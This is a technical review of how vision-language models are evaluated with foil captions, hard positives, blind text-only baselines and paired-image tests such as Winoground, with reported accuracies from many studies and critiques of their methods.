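Some foils test the use of the image better than others. A model could reject the red bear without using the image, because red bears are rare. And a single photograph may not show whether a bear is holding a stick or about to throw it. Zhao and colleagues mention the same problem with opening and closing a door.

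### Results for seven models

The seven models date from 2019 to 2022. LXMERT, UNITER and OSCAR rely on a separate program that first detects objects in the image. ViLT, ALBEF and TCL process the whole image and combine it with the text, while CLIP is a dual encoder. These are their accuracies in percent:

| Model | Object | Attribute | Relation | Spatial relations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 82.4 | 77.1 | 57.6 | 57.4 |
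| UNITER | 81.9 | 71.3 | 64.7 | 61.5 |
| OSCAR | 78.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 | 72.6 |
| ViLT | 86.3 | 80.4 | 63.8 | 66.6 |
| ALBEF | 81.1 | 79.3 | 66.5 | 64.6 |
| TCL | 81.6 | 78.3 | 63.9 | 59.4 |
| CLIP | 82.8 | 67.9 | 64.2 | 49.1 |

Relations were the hardest capability for every model except OSCAR, which did worst on attributes. CLIP did no better than guessing on spatial relations but had the highest score of any model on relations expressed by action verbs, at 74.1%, possibly because an action often changes what else is in the picture, whereas "on" and "under" can connect the same two objects.

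Among attributes, the models averaged about 79% on colour but 65% on size. Some of that gap may come from the captions, because whether an apple is "small" depends on the camera angle and on who is describing it. Some of the sizes counted as wrong may therefore be defensible.

The models also did worse on small objects and on objects near the edge of the image. CLIP's accuracy fell from 88.8% for large objects (more than 9,216 pixels in area) to 75.7% for small ones (at most 1,024 pixels). Its accuracy was also 12.0 points lower for objects at the margin of the image than for objects at the centre. This drop from centre to margin averaged 6.4 points for the three models that use an object detector and 2.8 for the three that process the whole image with the text. Zhao and colleagues suggest that detectors overlook objects cut off by the edge. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why CLIP,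 which has no detector, had the largest drop.

VL-CheckList calls its comparisons across object size and location tests of "invariance", but it only sorts existing photographs into groups, without changing the image or caption. Small objects are often different things from large ones (birds rather than buses, say), so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of what the object is. An invariance test in CheckList's sense would show the same object at two sizes.

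Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that models with high scores on VL-CheckList sometimes did worse on practical tasks. They did not investigate why.

### The missing invariance tests

VL-CheckList keeps CheckList's list of capabilities and its directional expectation test, but it has almost no equivalent of the invariance test, because every edit to a caption makes it false. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for not showing whether a model can cope when a synonym replaces a verb, but their own tests don't show this either.

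*Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022), an earlier adaptation of CheckList, relied much more on invariance. It tested image classifiers, which label a picture and read no text. Its program divides an image into patches and rotates, blurs, hides or shuffles them. The tester fills in a template such as "rotating p% of the patches leaves the label unchanged in q% of images". In one example, a classifier still recognised a cougar after the program rotated half the patches, but not after it shuffled them. The second result is not clearly an error, because people could disagree about whether the shuffled image still shows a cougar.

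VL-CheckList has no invariance tests for captions, so it would not detect a model that lowers its score whenever a caption looks edited, whether or not the edit makes it false. Such a model would pass every foil test. In the bear example, it might wrongly give "A black bear is gripping a stick" a score of 0.50, below the 0.65 it gave to the red bear.

### Hard positives

Kamath and colleagues found that some models do behave like this. They call a foil a "hard negative" and a small rewording that stays true a "hard positive". Their test gives each image an original caption c, a foil f and a harmless rewording h, and the model passes only if

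s(i, c) > s(i, f) and s(i, h) > s(i, f).

The two true captions may score differently, since "near" and "next to" do not mean exactly the same thing. A model that scores captions at random passes one time in three, because the foil is equally likely to rank first, second or third.

The test has 27,443 replacement items, built from VL-CheckList's attribute and relation foils, and 28,748 swap items, built from another benchmark. In one replacement item, "cutting board next to pan" has the foil "cutting board far from pan" and the rewording "cutting board near pan". In one swap item, "the crouched cat and the open door" has the foil "the open cat and the crouched door" and the rewording "the open door and the crouched cat".

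NegCLIP and DAC-LLM in the table below are versions of CLIP that other researchers trained further on foils. DAC-LLM's training also included new descriptions of each image from a language model. The last two models are Kamath and colleagues' own. "Foil" means only the original caption had to score higher than the foil, and "both" means the rewording had to as well. Results are in percent.

| Model | Replacement, foil | Replacement, both | Swap, foil | Swap, both |
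|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.1 |
| CLIP trained on foils | 73.9 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 60.5 |
| CLIP trained on foils and rewordings | 69.0 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 61.1 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

On replacement foils, DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP shrank from 26 points to two when models also had to rank the reworded true caption above the foil. This stricter rule lowers any score somewhat, and random guessing would lose 16.7 points, so little can be inferred from CLIP's loss of 14.9 points. DAC-LLM lost 38.7 points, and it ranked the foil between the two true captions in 40.1% of cases, compared with 23.2% for CLIP.

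DAC-LLM's average scores show the same thing. It gave original captions 0.160, foils 0.134 and harmless rewordings 0.131, so the true rewordings scored slightly lower than the false captions. On swaps, though, its lead over CLIP was 11.5 points under either rule, so that part of the improvement was real.

Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, in which every small edit made the caption false. A model could therefore reduce its training error by learning to detect edits, without learning which ones change the meaning. To correct this, they trained CLIP on 591,753 captions, each with one foil and one harmless rewording. Compared with training on foils alone, this raised the stricter score on replacements from 55.7% to 58.0% and on swaps from 60.5% to 61.1%.

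These gains were small and did not carry over well between kinds of edit. A model trained only on swapped captions scored 51.6% on replacements under the stricter rule. Adding freer paraphrases to the training of another model, SVLC, left its replacement score almost unchanged and cut its swap score from 61.6% to 45.4%.

### Larger rewordings

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, applied the same pass rule to rewordings that change more of the sentence. They started from SugarCrepe, a set of captions and foils, and had a language model write a second true caption for each image. Two experts corrected the results, leaving 4,757 items. One has these three captions:

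- **True:** "A tractor and two boats beside the water"
- **Also true:** "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water"
- **Foil:** "A tractor and two boats far from the water"

The foil shares more words with the first caption than the second caption does, so a model that relies on shared words will tend to wrongly pair the first caption with the foil.

Adding a second true caption changed the ranking of models. In the table, "one" is accuracy in percent with one true caption, and "two" is accuracy when both true captions must score higher than the foil.

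| Model | Relation replaced, one | Relation replaced, two | Objects swapped, one | Objects swapped, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.5 | 56.3 | 59.2 | 45.2 |
| ALBEF | 77.6 | 47.8 | 63.2 | 28.9 |
| BLIP | 68.4 | 56.8 | 66.2 | 47.4 |
| NegCLIP | 74.5 | 52.3 | 75.4 | 55.3 |

On replaced relations, ALBEF beat CLIP by seven points when each item had one true caption, but lost to it by more than eight when each had two. NegCLIP also fell behind CLIP on replaced relations with two true captions, but kept a clear lead on swapped objects. Training on foils therefore does not always produce a model that merely detects edits. People got every sampled item right in both categories.

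Dumpala and colleagues also compared the captions with each other, without the image. A dual encoder passes if the two true captions are more similar to each other than either is to the foil. CLIP passed on only 19.7% of the items with swapped objects, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. Its text encoder usually placed the foil closer to the true caption that used the same words. This suggests that much of the difficulty arises before CLIP compares the text with the image.

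When a model answers in words, testers can reword the question as well as the caption. *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) tests GPT-4o and two smaller models on the same sets of three captions, using several versions of each prompt.

### Accepting two true captions

Kamath's and Dumpala's teams test whether a model scores true captions higher than a foil, while EViL-Probe tests whether it labels each caption correctly on its own. To build it, Bexte and colleagues sorted about 1.5 million pairs of texts from existing benchmarks, including VL-CheckList and VALSE, by the linguistic feature each pair tests. In most pairs one text is false, but in some both are true, such as "A car smashed into a tree" and "A vehicle smashed into a tree".

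A model is right on a pair only if it labels both texts correctly, so random labelling gives 25%. These are averages over the categories:

| Model | One true, one false | Both true |
|---|---|---|
| VILLA | 24% | 75% |
| ALBEF | 29% | 41% |
| BLIP | 29% | 65% |

VILLA accepted most texts, true or false, so its 75% is not a sign of understanding. A model that accepted every text would score 100% in the last column and 0% in the middle one.

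ALBEF and BLIP are harder to compare. They tie on pairs with a false text, and Bexte and colleagues interpret BLIP's lead on the other pairs as better performance. But BLIP may simply accept captions more readily, which would help it on true texts and hurt it on false ones, and the two effects could cancel out in the middle column. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would need to report how often each model accepts true texts and false texts within the same category.

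### Measuring both reactions

Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, measures how much the score changes when a caption is replaced with a paraphrase or a foil. A program wrote up to six paraphrases and six foils per caption for 40,000 MS-COCO photographs with five captions each. Most of the simpler paraphrases add a phrase, such as "In this image", while others change the grammar or substitute a synonym. Each foil changes one object, colour or number.

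Lee reports three measures:

- **Invariance error:** the average of |s(i, c) − s(i, h)|, where h is a paraphrase. Lower is better.
- **Sensitivity:** the average of s(i, c) − s(i, f), where f is a foil. Higher is better.
- **Positive rate:** Lee's name for pairwise accuracy.

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
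| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| SigLIP base, 224 pixels | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP2 base, 224 pixels | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

The first two columns are hard to compare between models because one model's scores may cover a wider range than another's. Dividing sensitivity by invariance error corrects for this. The ratio is 3 for the smaller CLIP, 5 for OpenCLIP and 6 for EVA02-CLIP, so a foil moved their scores several times as far as a paraphrase did. For SigLIP2 the ratio is only 0.2, so a paraphrase moved its scores further than a foil did.

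CLIP's positive rate was 95% for objects, 83% for colours and 66% for numbers. When the program paraphrased a caption before adding the error, CLIP's overall rate fell from 86.6% to 74.7%, while EVA02-CLIP's stayed at about 90%. The wording of a false caption can therefore make its error harder for some models to detect.

The SigLIP result needs confirming, because a fault in the experimental set-up could produce the same numbers. Lee suggests that SigLIP does badly because it is trained to score each image-text pair separately, whereas CLIP is trained to compare captions for the same image against each other. But SigLIP is good at classifying photographs, which it does by comparing an image with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", so it would be strange if it did no better than chance when a caption changes from "dog" to "cat".

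### Training on generated foils: HNC

Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023), in *HNC*, used foils mainly as training data. Their program works from scene graphs, which are structured records of the objects in a picture, their attributes and how they relate to each other. It has 12 sentence templates, covering attributes, relations, counting, existence and simple logic. For each picture it:

1. fills a template with facts from the scene graph to make a true caption
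2. replaces one fact with something else from the same picture, so that the foil mentions things that are really there
3. rejects replacements that make no sense, such as eating a table
4. checks the positions of the objects, in case the scene graph omits a relation that makes the foil true.

This produced about 16.4 million training captions for 74,942 images. For testing, 19 people wrote 3,201 captions for another 100 images.

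The true captions and foils come from the same templates, so a model cannot lower its training error by rejecting every sentence that sounds like a template. This partly guards against the model learning to detect edits. Some templates can also state the same fact in different words, so a model may see more than one true wording. However, the program pairs each true caption only with a foil, whereas Kamath and colleagues also used harmless rewordings.

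Dönmez and colleagues trained several older models on this data. VisualBERT's accuracy on the hand-written test rose from 48.3% to 67.9%, where guessing gives 50%. On VALSE, which uses different kinds of sentences, its accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 54.4%. Most of that gain came from a few abilities that the templates cover. Accuracy on existence rose by 16 points, but accuracy on spatial relations reached only 51.4%, even though several templates describe where things are.

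Training on more varied foils seems to help models generalise. VisualBERT trained on FOIL-COCO, where every foil has one wrong noun, improved from 43.7% to 79.0% on that kind of foil but averaged only 50.2% on the rest of VALSE. With the same amount of training data from HNC, which has more varied foils, it averaged 52.3%. HNC also helped modestly outside foil tests. After further training on a question-answering task, VisualBERT scored 56.9%, compared with 53.5% without HNC.

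### Checklists for AI judges

Developers now often use one AI model to grade the output of another. Researchers can run a directional expectation test on the grading model by planting an error in a good answer and checking whether the grade falls.

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built a set of this kind, called FBI, in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then introduced errors into its answers, for instance by changing "1987" to "1887" or πr² to 2πr. People checked every edited answer. The set has 1,884 answers with errors and 516 with harmless changes, mostly paraphrases, which should not affect the grade.

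Doddapaneni and colleagues report that the five judges they tested missed more than half of the errors on average. When GPT-4-Turbo graded one answer at a time and explained its grade, the grade did not change for 57% of errors in long-form writing, 54% of factual errors and 25% of errors in reasoning. It also changed the grade for 29% of the harmless edits, so some of its grade changes in response to errors may have been chance variation.

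Giving GPT-4-Turbo detailed grading criteria made its grades more consistent, but it also missed more errors. It changed the grade for only 4% of harmless edits but missed 85% of the writing errors. Llama 3 70B, given the original answer as a reference, gave full marks to at most 5% of the answers in any error category, but to only 13% of the harmless versions. It penalised almost any difference from the reference, much as some versions of CLIP penalised any edited caption.

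*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to images with a benchmark called FOCUS. It has more than 4,000 edited outputs, which are either written answers about an image or images that a model generated from a prompt. An edited image might show a blue car instead of the red one in the prompt, or a shadow that points towards the light. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B judged the outputs.

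With a plain prompt and one output at a time, the four judges missed 32% to 44% of errors in written answers and 46% to 55% of errors in images. They missed only 12% to 16% in answers and 18% to 26% in images when they compared the original and edited versions side by side on specific criteria. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend side-by-side comparison.

The harmless edits make that recommendation less convincing. This table gives the share of edits that affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's grade or choice:

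| Method | Errors in answers | Harmless edits to answers | Errors in images | Harmless edits to images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output, plain prompt | 67.7% | 56.6% | 53.8% | 45.3% |
| Side by side, specific criteria | 88.4% | 87.3% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| One output, with the original as reference | 84.9% | 82.7% | 78.3% | 69.6% |

When Gemini compared two versions side by side, harmless edits affected its choice about as often as real errors did. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that judges tend to pick a winner even when both versions are equally good. Some of the harmless edits may also be borderline, because they include attempted errors that reviewers decided did not deserve a penalty. Even so, Gemini's choice can be informative to a developer who already knows that one of the two outputs contains an error, but it isn't evidence that an error exists.

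Gemini missed the fewest errors in most of the side-by-side comparisons, but it may have had an advantage because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original answers and planted the errors in them, and a related Google model made the images. More reasoning did not reliably help the judges, and in side-by-side comparisons it generally made them miss more errors. Sometimes a judge described the planted error in its explanation and still left the grade unchanged.

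## Telling the caption from the foil without the image

Researchers use foils to test whether a model uses the image. A blind baseline is a system that chooses between caption and foil without seeing the image. If a blind baseline can pick the true caption in 80% of pairs, a vision-language model could reach 80% in the same way, so that score alone would not be evidence that it used the image.

Any regular difference between captions and foils can help a blind baseline. Three kinds are common:

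- **Distributional bias:** some words are more common in foils than in captions, or the reverse. If only foils contained "not", a program could find every foil by searching for that word.
- **Plausibility bias:** the foil describes something unlikely or is bad English. For the caption "The boy is playing in the park", a benchmark called ARO has the foil "The park is playing in the boy."
- **Length bias:** foils tend to be longer or shorter than captions. Adding "and a trash can" to a caption makes a longer foil.

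Parcalabescu and colleagues described the first two when they built VALSE. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, added the third.

### Word frequencies in FOIL-COCO

Shekhar and colleagues had tried a blind baseline on FOIL-COCO, their set of captions with one wrong noun. It scored 55.6%, which seemed reassuring. Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, then trained a simpler classifier that knew only which words a caption contained, not their order. These are its results with different inputs:

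| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image features only | 50.0% |
| Words only | 89.3% |
| Words and image features | 88.4% |
| Words and a list of the objects in the image | 96.5% |
| People (majority of three) | 92.9% |

Using the words alone gave nearly the human score, and adding ordinary image features did not improve it. Adding the object list did improve it, but the list came from the same labels that Shekhar and colleagues had used to make the foils.

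Madhyastha and colleagues also estimated which word most influenced each of the words-only classifier's decisions. In 96.56% of cases it was the foiled word, such as "ball" in "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes". Shekhar and colleagues had used different noun pairs in the training and test data, but a noun can still be more common in foils than in captions, whichever noun it replaced.

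The first blind baseline had been too weak to reveal the bias. Even the same general type of network, a recurrent one that processes the words in order, scored 85.1% when Madhyastha and colleagues trained their own version.

### Plausibility in VALSE and ARO

A blind baseline does not need training on the benchmark. Parcalabescu and colleagues gave VALSE's sentences to GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early language models, and counted how often the caption had the lower perplexity (the higher average probability per token). The table compares them with two models that saw the images, in percent:

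| Test | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | CLIP | ViLBERT 12-in-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 77.2 | 75.0 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| Participants swapped | 72.2 | 76.9 | 68.6 | 58.9 |
| Verb replaced | 65.4 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| Plurality | 53.1 | 51.9 | 56.2 | 72.4 |
| Counting, adversarial | 69.5 | 45.3 | 57.5 | 77.3 |

On spatial relations, both text-only models beat every vision-language model in the study. The captions and foils were therefore not equally plausible as sentences, even though each preposition was about as common in both and a language model had suggested the replacements to fit the sentence.

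The adversarial counting result shows the risk of relying on one baseline. GPT-1 identified the caption in 69.5% of pairs, but testing GPT-2 alone would have suggested that the text contains no clues to which sentence is the caption.

Parcalabescu and colleagues treat the text-only score as a minimum that a vision-language model should exceed. ViLBERT 12-in-1 scores below it on spatial relations, but this does not mean that it chose the more plausible sentence. If it had always chosen the sentence that GPT-1 scored as more plausible, it would have matched GPT-1's 77.2%.

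The problem is worse in ARO, which *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced to test whether models understand attributes, relations and word order. In its word-order tasks, the model has to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the language model Flan-T5 picked the right MS-COCO caption 98.0% of the time without the image. CLIP scored 46.0% with the image.

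A high blind score weakens the evidence from passes more than from failures. CLIP could have rejected a scrambled caption either because it did not match the picture or because it was not grammatical English, but it often failed to do so. ARO is therefore still good evidence that CLIP makes little use of word order. NegCLIP, whose training included such foils, scored 86.0% on the same task, but this is weak evidence that it learned to relate word order to the picture.

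### Better foils and a filter: SugarCrepe

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ran two text-only models on three benchmarks, including ARO and VL-CheckList. Vera scores how plausible a statement is, and the other model scores grammar. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model beat all 17 versions of CLIP tested. VL-CheckList's foils included "Empty zebras" and "The bush speaking in the garden."

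They then built SugarCrepe, a set of 7,512 caption-foil pairs, in three steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote foils for MS-COCO captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical.
2. People compared the foils with the images and removed any that were true. Changing "child" to "girl", for example, may leave a caption correct.
3. A program removed pairs until neither text-only model could tell captions from foils.

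For the third step, let g₁ be Vera's score for the caption minus its score for the foil, and g₂ the same difference in grammar scores. Each pair is a point (g₁, g₂) in a square centred on zero. The program divides the square into small cells and matches each cell with the one opposite it across the centre. If one cell holds 50 pairs and its opposite holds 20, the program keeps 20 from each. Afterwards, positive and negative differences are about equally common, so choosing the higher-scoring sentence finds the caption about half the time. Vera's accuracy on the finished set was 49–50%, and the grammar model's was 50%.

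The new foils also showed that much of the apparent gain from training on foils had come from learning to recognise badly made ones. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MS-COCO with and without foils that replaced a word. Adding these foils to the training raised accuracy from 77.1% to 94.5% on test foils made by the older rules, close to the human score of 95.3%. On SugarCrepe's replacement foils, it raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 88.3%, while people scored 98.7%.

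### Seventeen benchmarks

Udandarao and colleagues surveyed 17 benchmarks and ran blind tests on many of them, including SugarCrepe. Their first baseline used LLaMA 2 to score each sentence without the image, both by total log-probability and by average log-probability per token. The average mainly reflects plausibility, while the total also reflects length because each extra token lowers it.

Suppose a caption has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −3.0, and its foil has 13 tokens with an average of −2.8. The foil has the higher average, but the caption has the higher total, −30 against −36.4. Roughly this happened with SugarCrepe's foils that add an object, where LLaMA 2 scored the caption higher in only 16.3% of pairs by the average but in 92.0% by the total. Always picking the shorter sentence would probably do about as well as using the total.

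The other baselines, called BlindCap, were caption-writing models. Udandarao and colleagues trained one on captions alone and another on images with captions, then tested both without images. They also fine-tuned a copy of each on MS-COCO captions. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | CLIP, with image | LLaMA 2, average | LLaMA 2, total | Best BlindCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
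| VL-CheckList | 71.6 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 79.2 |
| SugarCrepe | 72.9 | 52.5 | 70.9 | 82.4 |
| VALSE | 64.0 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 62.8 |

Fine-tuning on MS-COCO raised BlindCap's best score on SugarCrepe from 79.0% to 82.4%. SugarCrepe's true captions come from MS-COCO and its foils from ChatGPT, so a model trained on the writing of MS-COCO's annotators has an advantage. The same fine-tuning did not help on VL-CheckList, whose captions come from other collections.

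These comparisons make the blind models look somewhat better than they are, because the last column shows the best of four models and this CLIP is a small version from 2021. VALSE is also a better test than its average suggests, because the blind models stayed close to 50% on plurality and on most of the counting pairs.

### Why one filter was not enough

SugarCrepe's filter had worked against the two models it used. Udandarao and colleagues tried the grammar model again, along with three others that had played no part in the filtering:

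| Text-only model | Object added | Relation replaced | Average of seven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar model used in the filter | 46.2 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
| Related model trained to judge paraphrases | 88.5 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| Related model trained to spot duplicate questions | 96.6 | 63.1 | 68.5 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 97.2 | 74.0 | 79.5 |

The filter balanced two numbers for each pair. Any feature that those numbers do not capture, such as length or the style of MS-COCO captions, can still separate captions from foils. Adding more models to the filter would remove more of these features, but each added model would also discard more pairs, and a new model might still separate captions from foils using some other feature.

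Lin and colleagues had already found a leak of this kind. They gave BLIP, a model that can write captions, images of random noise and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences in each SugarCrepe pair. The true caption still got the higher probability in 71% to 77% of pairs. Yet Flan-T5 scored only 40.9% in their test on added words, well below the 97.2% above for added objects. This is probably because Lin and colleagues averaged over tokens, which removes most of the advantage of shorter sentences.

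### What a high blind score does not prove

Even if a test can be passed using only part of the input, a model given the full input may not be relying on that shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this distinction on SNLI's pairs of premises and hypotheses. A RoBERTa model given only one sentence from each pair was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for one given both.

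They selected examples that a simple model or a model not shown the premise had got right, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," the original premise puts her in a green field and the new one puts her in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and be wrong. The model that saw both sentences was right at least 76% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the answer changed from "neutral" to "follows". It had learned to use the premise even though its training data often made that unnecessary.

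A blind baseline is a different model from the one under test, so its results are evidence about the data, not about the tested model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) makes this point and adds that removing part of the input from the original model is also inconclusive. The model may behave strangely because it has never seen an incomplete input.

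A low blind score does not rule out shortcuts, because some are visible only in the full input, according to *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). In several SNLI examples, the premise mentions a camera, the hypothesis is that a child is crying, and the correct label is "contradiction", presumably because people smile for cameras. A model could learn to link "camera" and "crying" to that label without working out what either sentence means. A vision-language model could also match "surfboard" to any picture of a beach, and a blind baseline would not reveal it.

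A model can be right to prefer the more plausible caption, because plausible captions are more often true. Suppose "a man on a chair" is 20 times as common as "a man under a chair", and a blurred photograph fits "under" four times as well as "on". By Bayes' rule, "on" is still five times as likely to be true, and a good captioning system should choose it. This reasoning does not apply to foils such as "The park is playing in the boy", which no captioning system needs to consider.

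Lin and colleagues turned this reasoning into an adjustable score, P(t | i)/P(t)^α, where t is the sentence and i the image. Setting α = 0 keeps the preference for common sentences, and α = 1 divides it out. They estimated P(t) by giving BLIP random noise in place of the image. On scrambled captions from Flickr, another photograph collection, BLIP's accuracy fell from 99.5% at α = 0 to 44.5% at α = 1, so much of its success came from the text. On SugarCrepe's foils with added words, accuracy was 91.0% at α = 0, 85.9% at α = 1 and 97.4% at the best setting in between.

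To find out whether a particular model relies on text, a tester can show it an image that contradicts a familiar fact. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses generated pictures, such as one of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. The model has to accept "The Statue of Liberty is holding a sword" and reject the same sentence with "torch". A wrong answer could have other causes, so the model first has to pass three checks: it must identify what the real statue holds, recognise the statue in the picture, and give the unusual answer when a written description supports it. A model that passes all three and then fails with the picture alone is probably relying on text. Lee and colleagues found that almost every model they tested, with the exception of GPT-4o, relied on text to a significant extent.

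### Remedies and what they cost

Balancing word frequencies removes the simplest cues, but much bias can remain, as in VALSE's spatial relations. Balancing also restricts which foils a tester can use and can require awkward true captions, such as VALSE's "exactly one" sentences.

Using several foils per caption, as *ColorFoil* does, makes guessing less successful. But it does not help if all the foils have the same flaw. Given only the text, Flan-T5 picked the true caption over ARO's four scrambled ones 98.0% of the time. People also have to check each foil. If 5% of foils are accidentally true, about 19% of items with four foils contain at least one true foil (1 − 0.95⁴). Udandarao and colleagues suggest also adding more true captions, as the tests with harmless rewordings do.

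They also recommend taking captions and foils from one source. If a language model writes both, its style no longer identifies the foil, but people have to check the captions as well as the foils, and the text is less like what people write. If people write both, the work is slower and more expensive. Matching two images with two captions is an even stricter test, because a model that always prefers the same sentence will get one of the images wrong.

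Reporting the blind score next to the ordinary one takes little extra work. If a model is right on a share a of pairs and a blind baseline is right on a share b, then the model is right and the baseline wrong on at least a − b of all pairs. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, for example, BLIP scored 91.0% with the real image and 77.1% with noise, so using the real image corrected its choice in at least 13.9% of pairs.

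This is useful only if the blind baseline is strong. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose training it on the benchmark itself. They split the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested every question. On VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, this raised the model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%. The answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2".

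Removing the most predictable questions also has a drawback, since it can change a benchmark's mix of questions. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. For a model fine-tuned on similar questions, the score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. But the filters removed 85.7% of one question type and 2.3% of another.

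### Recent models without images

The largest models can also do well on text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, and they often described images they had not been given. A small text-only model trained on a set of chest X-ray questions beat the large models and radiologists on held-out questions.

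The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that normally scores 70% would score about 50% by tossing a coin, which is 71% of its normal accuracy. But guessing cannot explain the whole figure, because GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess. A blind test that asks for guesses may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

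Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Some of that drop results from the method itself, because a model that gave the same answers with and without the image would score zero on the remaining questions. With five options per question, three models guessing independently would remove about half of the questions even if the text held no clues. Asadi and colleagues say the results are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering, and do not claim that models never use images.

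Comparing a model's answers with and without the image gives at best indirect evidence about a single answer. A model may give the same answer both times because the image confirmed what the text suggested. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison as a behavioural proxy, and tests whether the same information can be recovered from the model's internal state.

Some new benchmarks do pass the blind check. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each of 540 images, one of them from the image alone. Without the images, six open models answered about 1–9% correctly. But writing such questions automatically was not reliable. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers to the questions written from the image alone, compared with 12–22% for the other three kinds.

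## Changing the image as well as the caption

An ordinary foil test has only one image per item, so the original caption is always right. Adding a second image that matches the foil removes the advantage a blind baseline gets from picking the more plausible caption without using the image. If the baseline rates "a dog on a sofa" as more plausible than "a dog under a sofa", it will choose that caption for both images and get one wrong. If an item counts only when both answers are right, the baseline scores zero.

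### Four scores per item

Let image i match caption c, and let image j match the foil f. The model then produces four matching scores, two for correct pairings and two for wrong ones:

| | Caption c | Foil f |
|---|---|---|
| Image i | s(i, c), match | s(i, f), mismatch |
| Image j | s(j, c), mismatch | s(j, f), match |

Three measures use these scores:

- **Image-to-text score:** the share of items on which each image scores higher with its own caption, so s(i, c) > s(i, f) and s(j, f) > s(j, c).
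- **Text-to-image score:** the share on which each caption scores higher with its own image, so s(i, c) > s(j, c) and s(j, f) > s(i, f).
- **Group score:** the share on which all four of these comparisons are right.

If the four scores were random numbers, a model would pass in the image-to-text direction 1/4 of the time, because passing requires two comparisons that share no scores, and each comes out right half the time. The same holds for the text-to-image direction.

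The group score requires both matches to score higher than both mismatches. Four different scores can fall in 24 orders, all equally likely here. The matches take the top two places in four of those orders, since there are two ways to order the matches and two ways to order the mismatches, so chance is 4/24, or 1/6. This is higher than the 1/16 given by multiplying the 1/4 chances for the two directions, because both directions use the same four scores. A high s(i, c), for example, helps in both.

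### Winoground

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced these measures in *Winoground* and called the first two the text score and the image score. Four experts wrote 400 items, each with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". They then searched a commercial photo library for an image to fit each caption. A model that only checks which words suit a picture cannot tell the two captions apart.

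These are some of the results in percent:

| | Image-to-text | Text-to-image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

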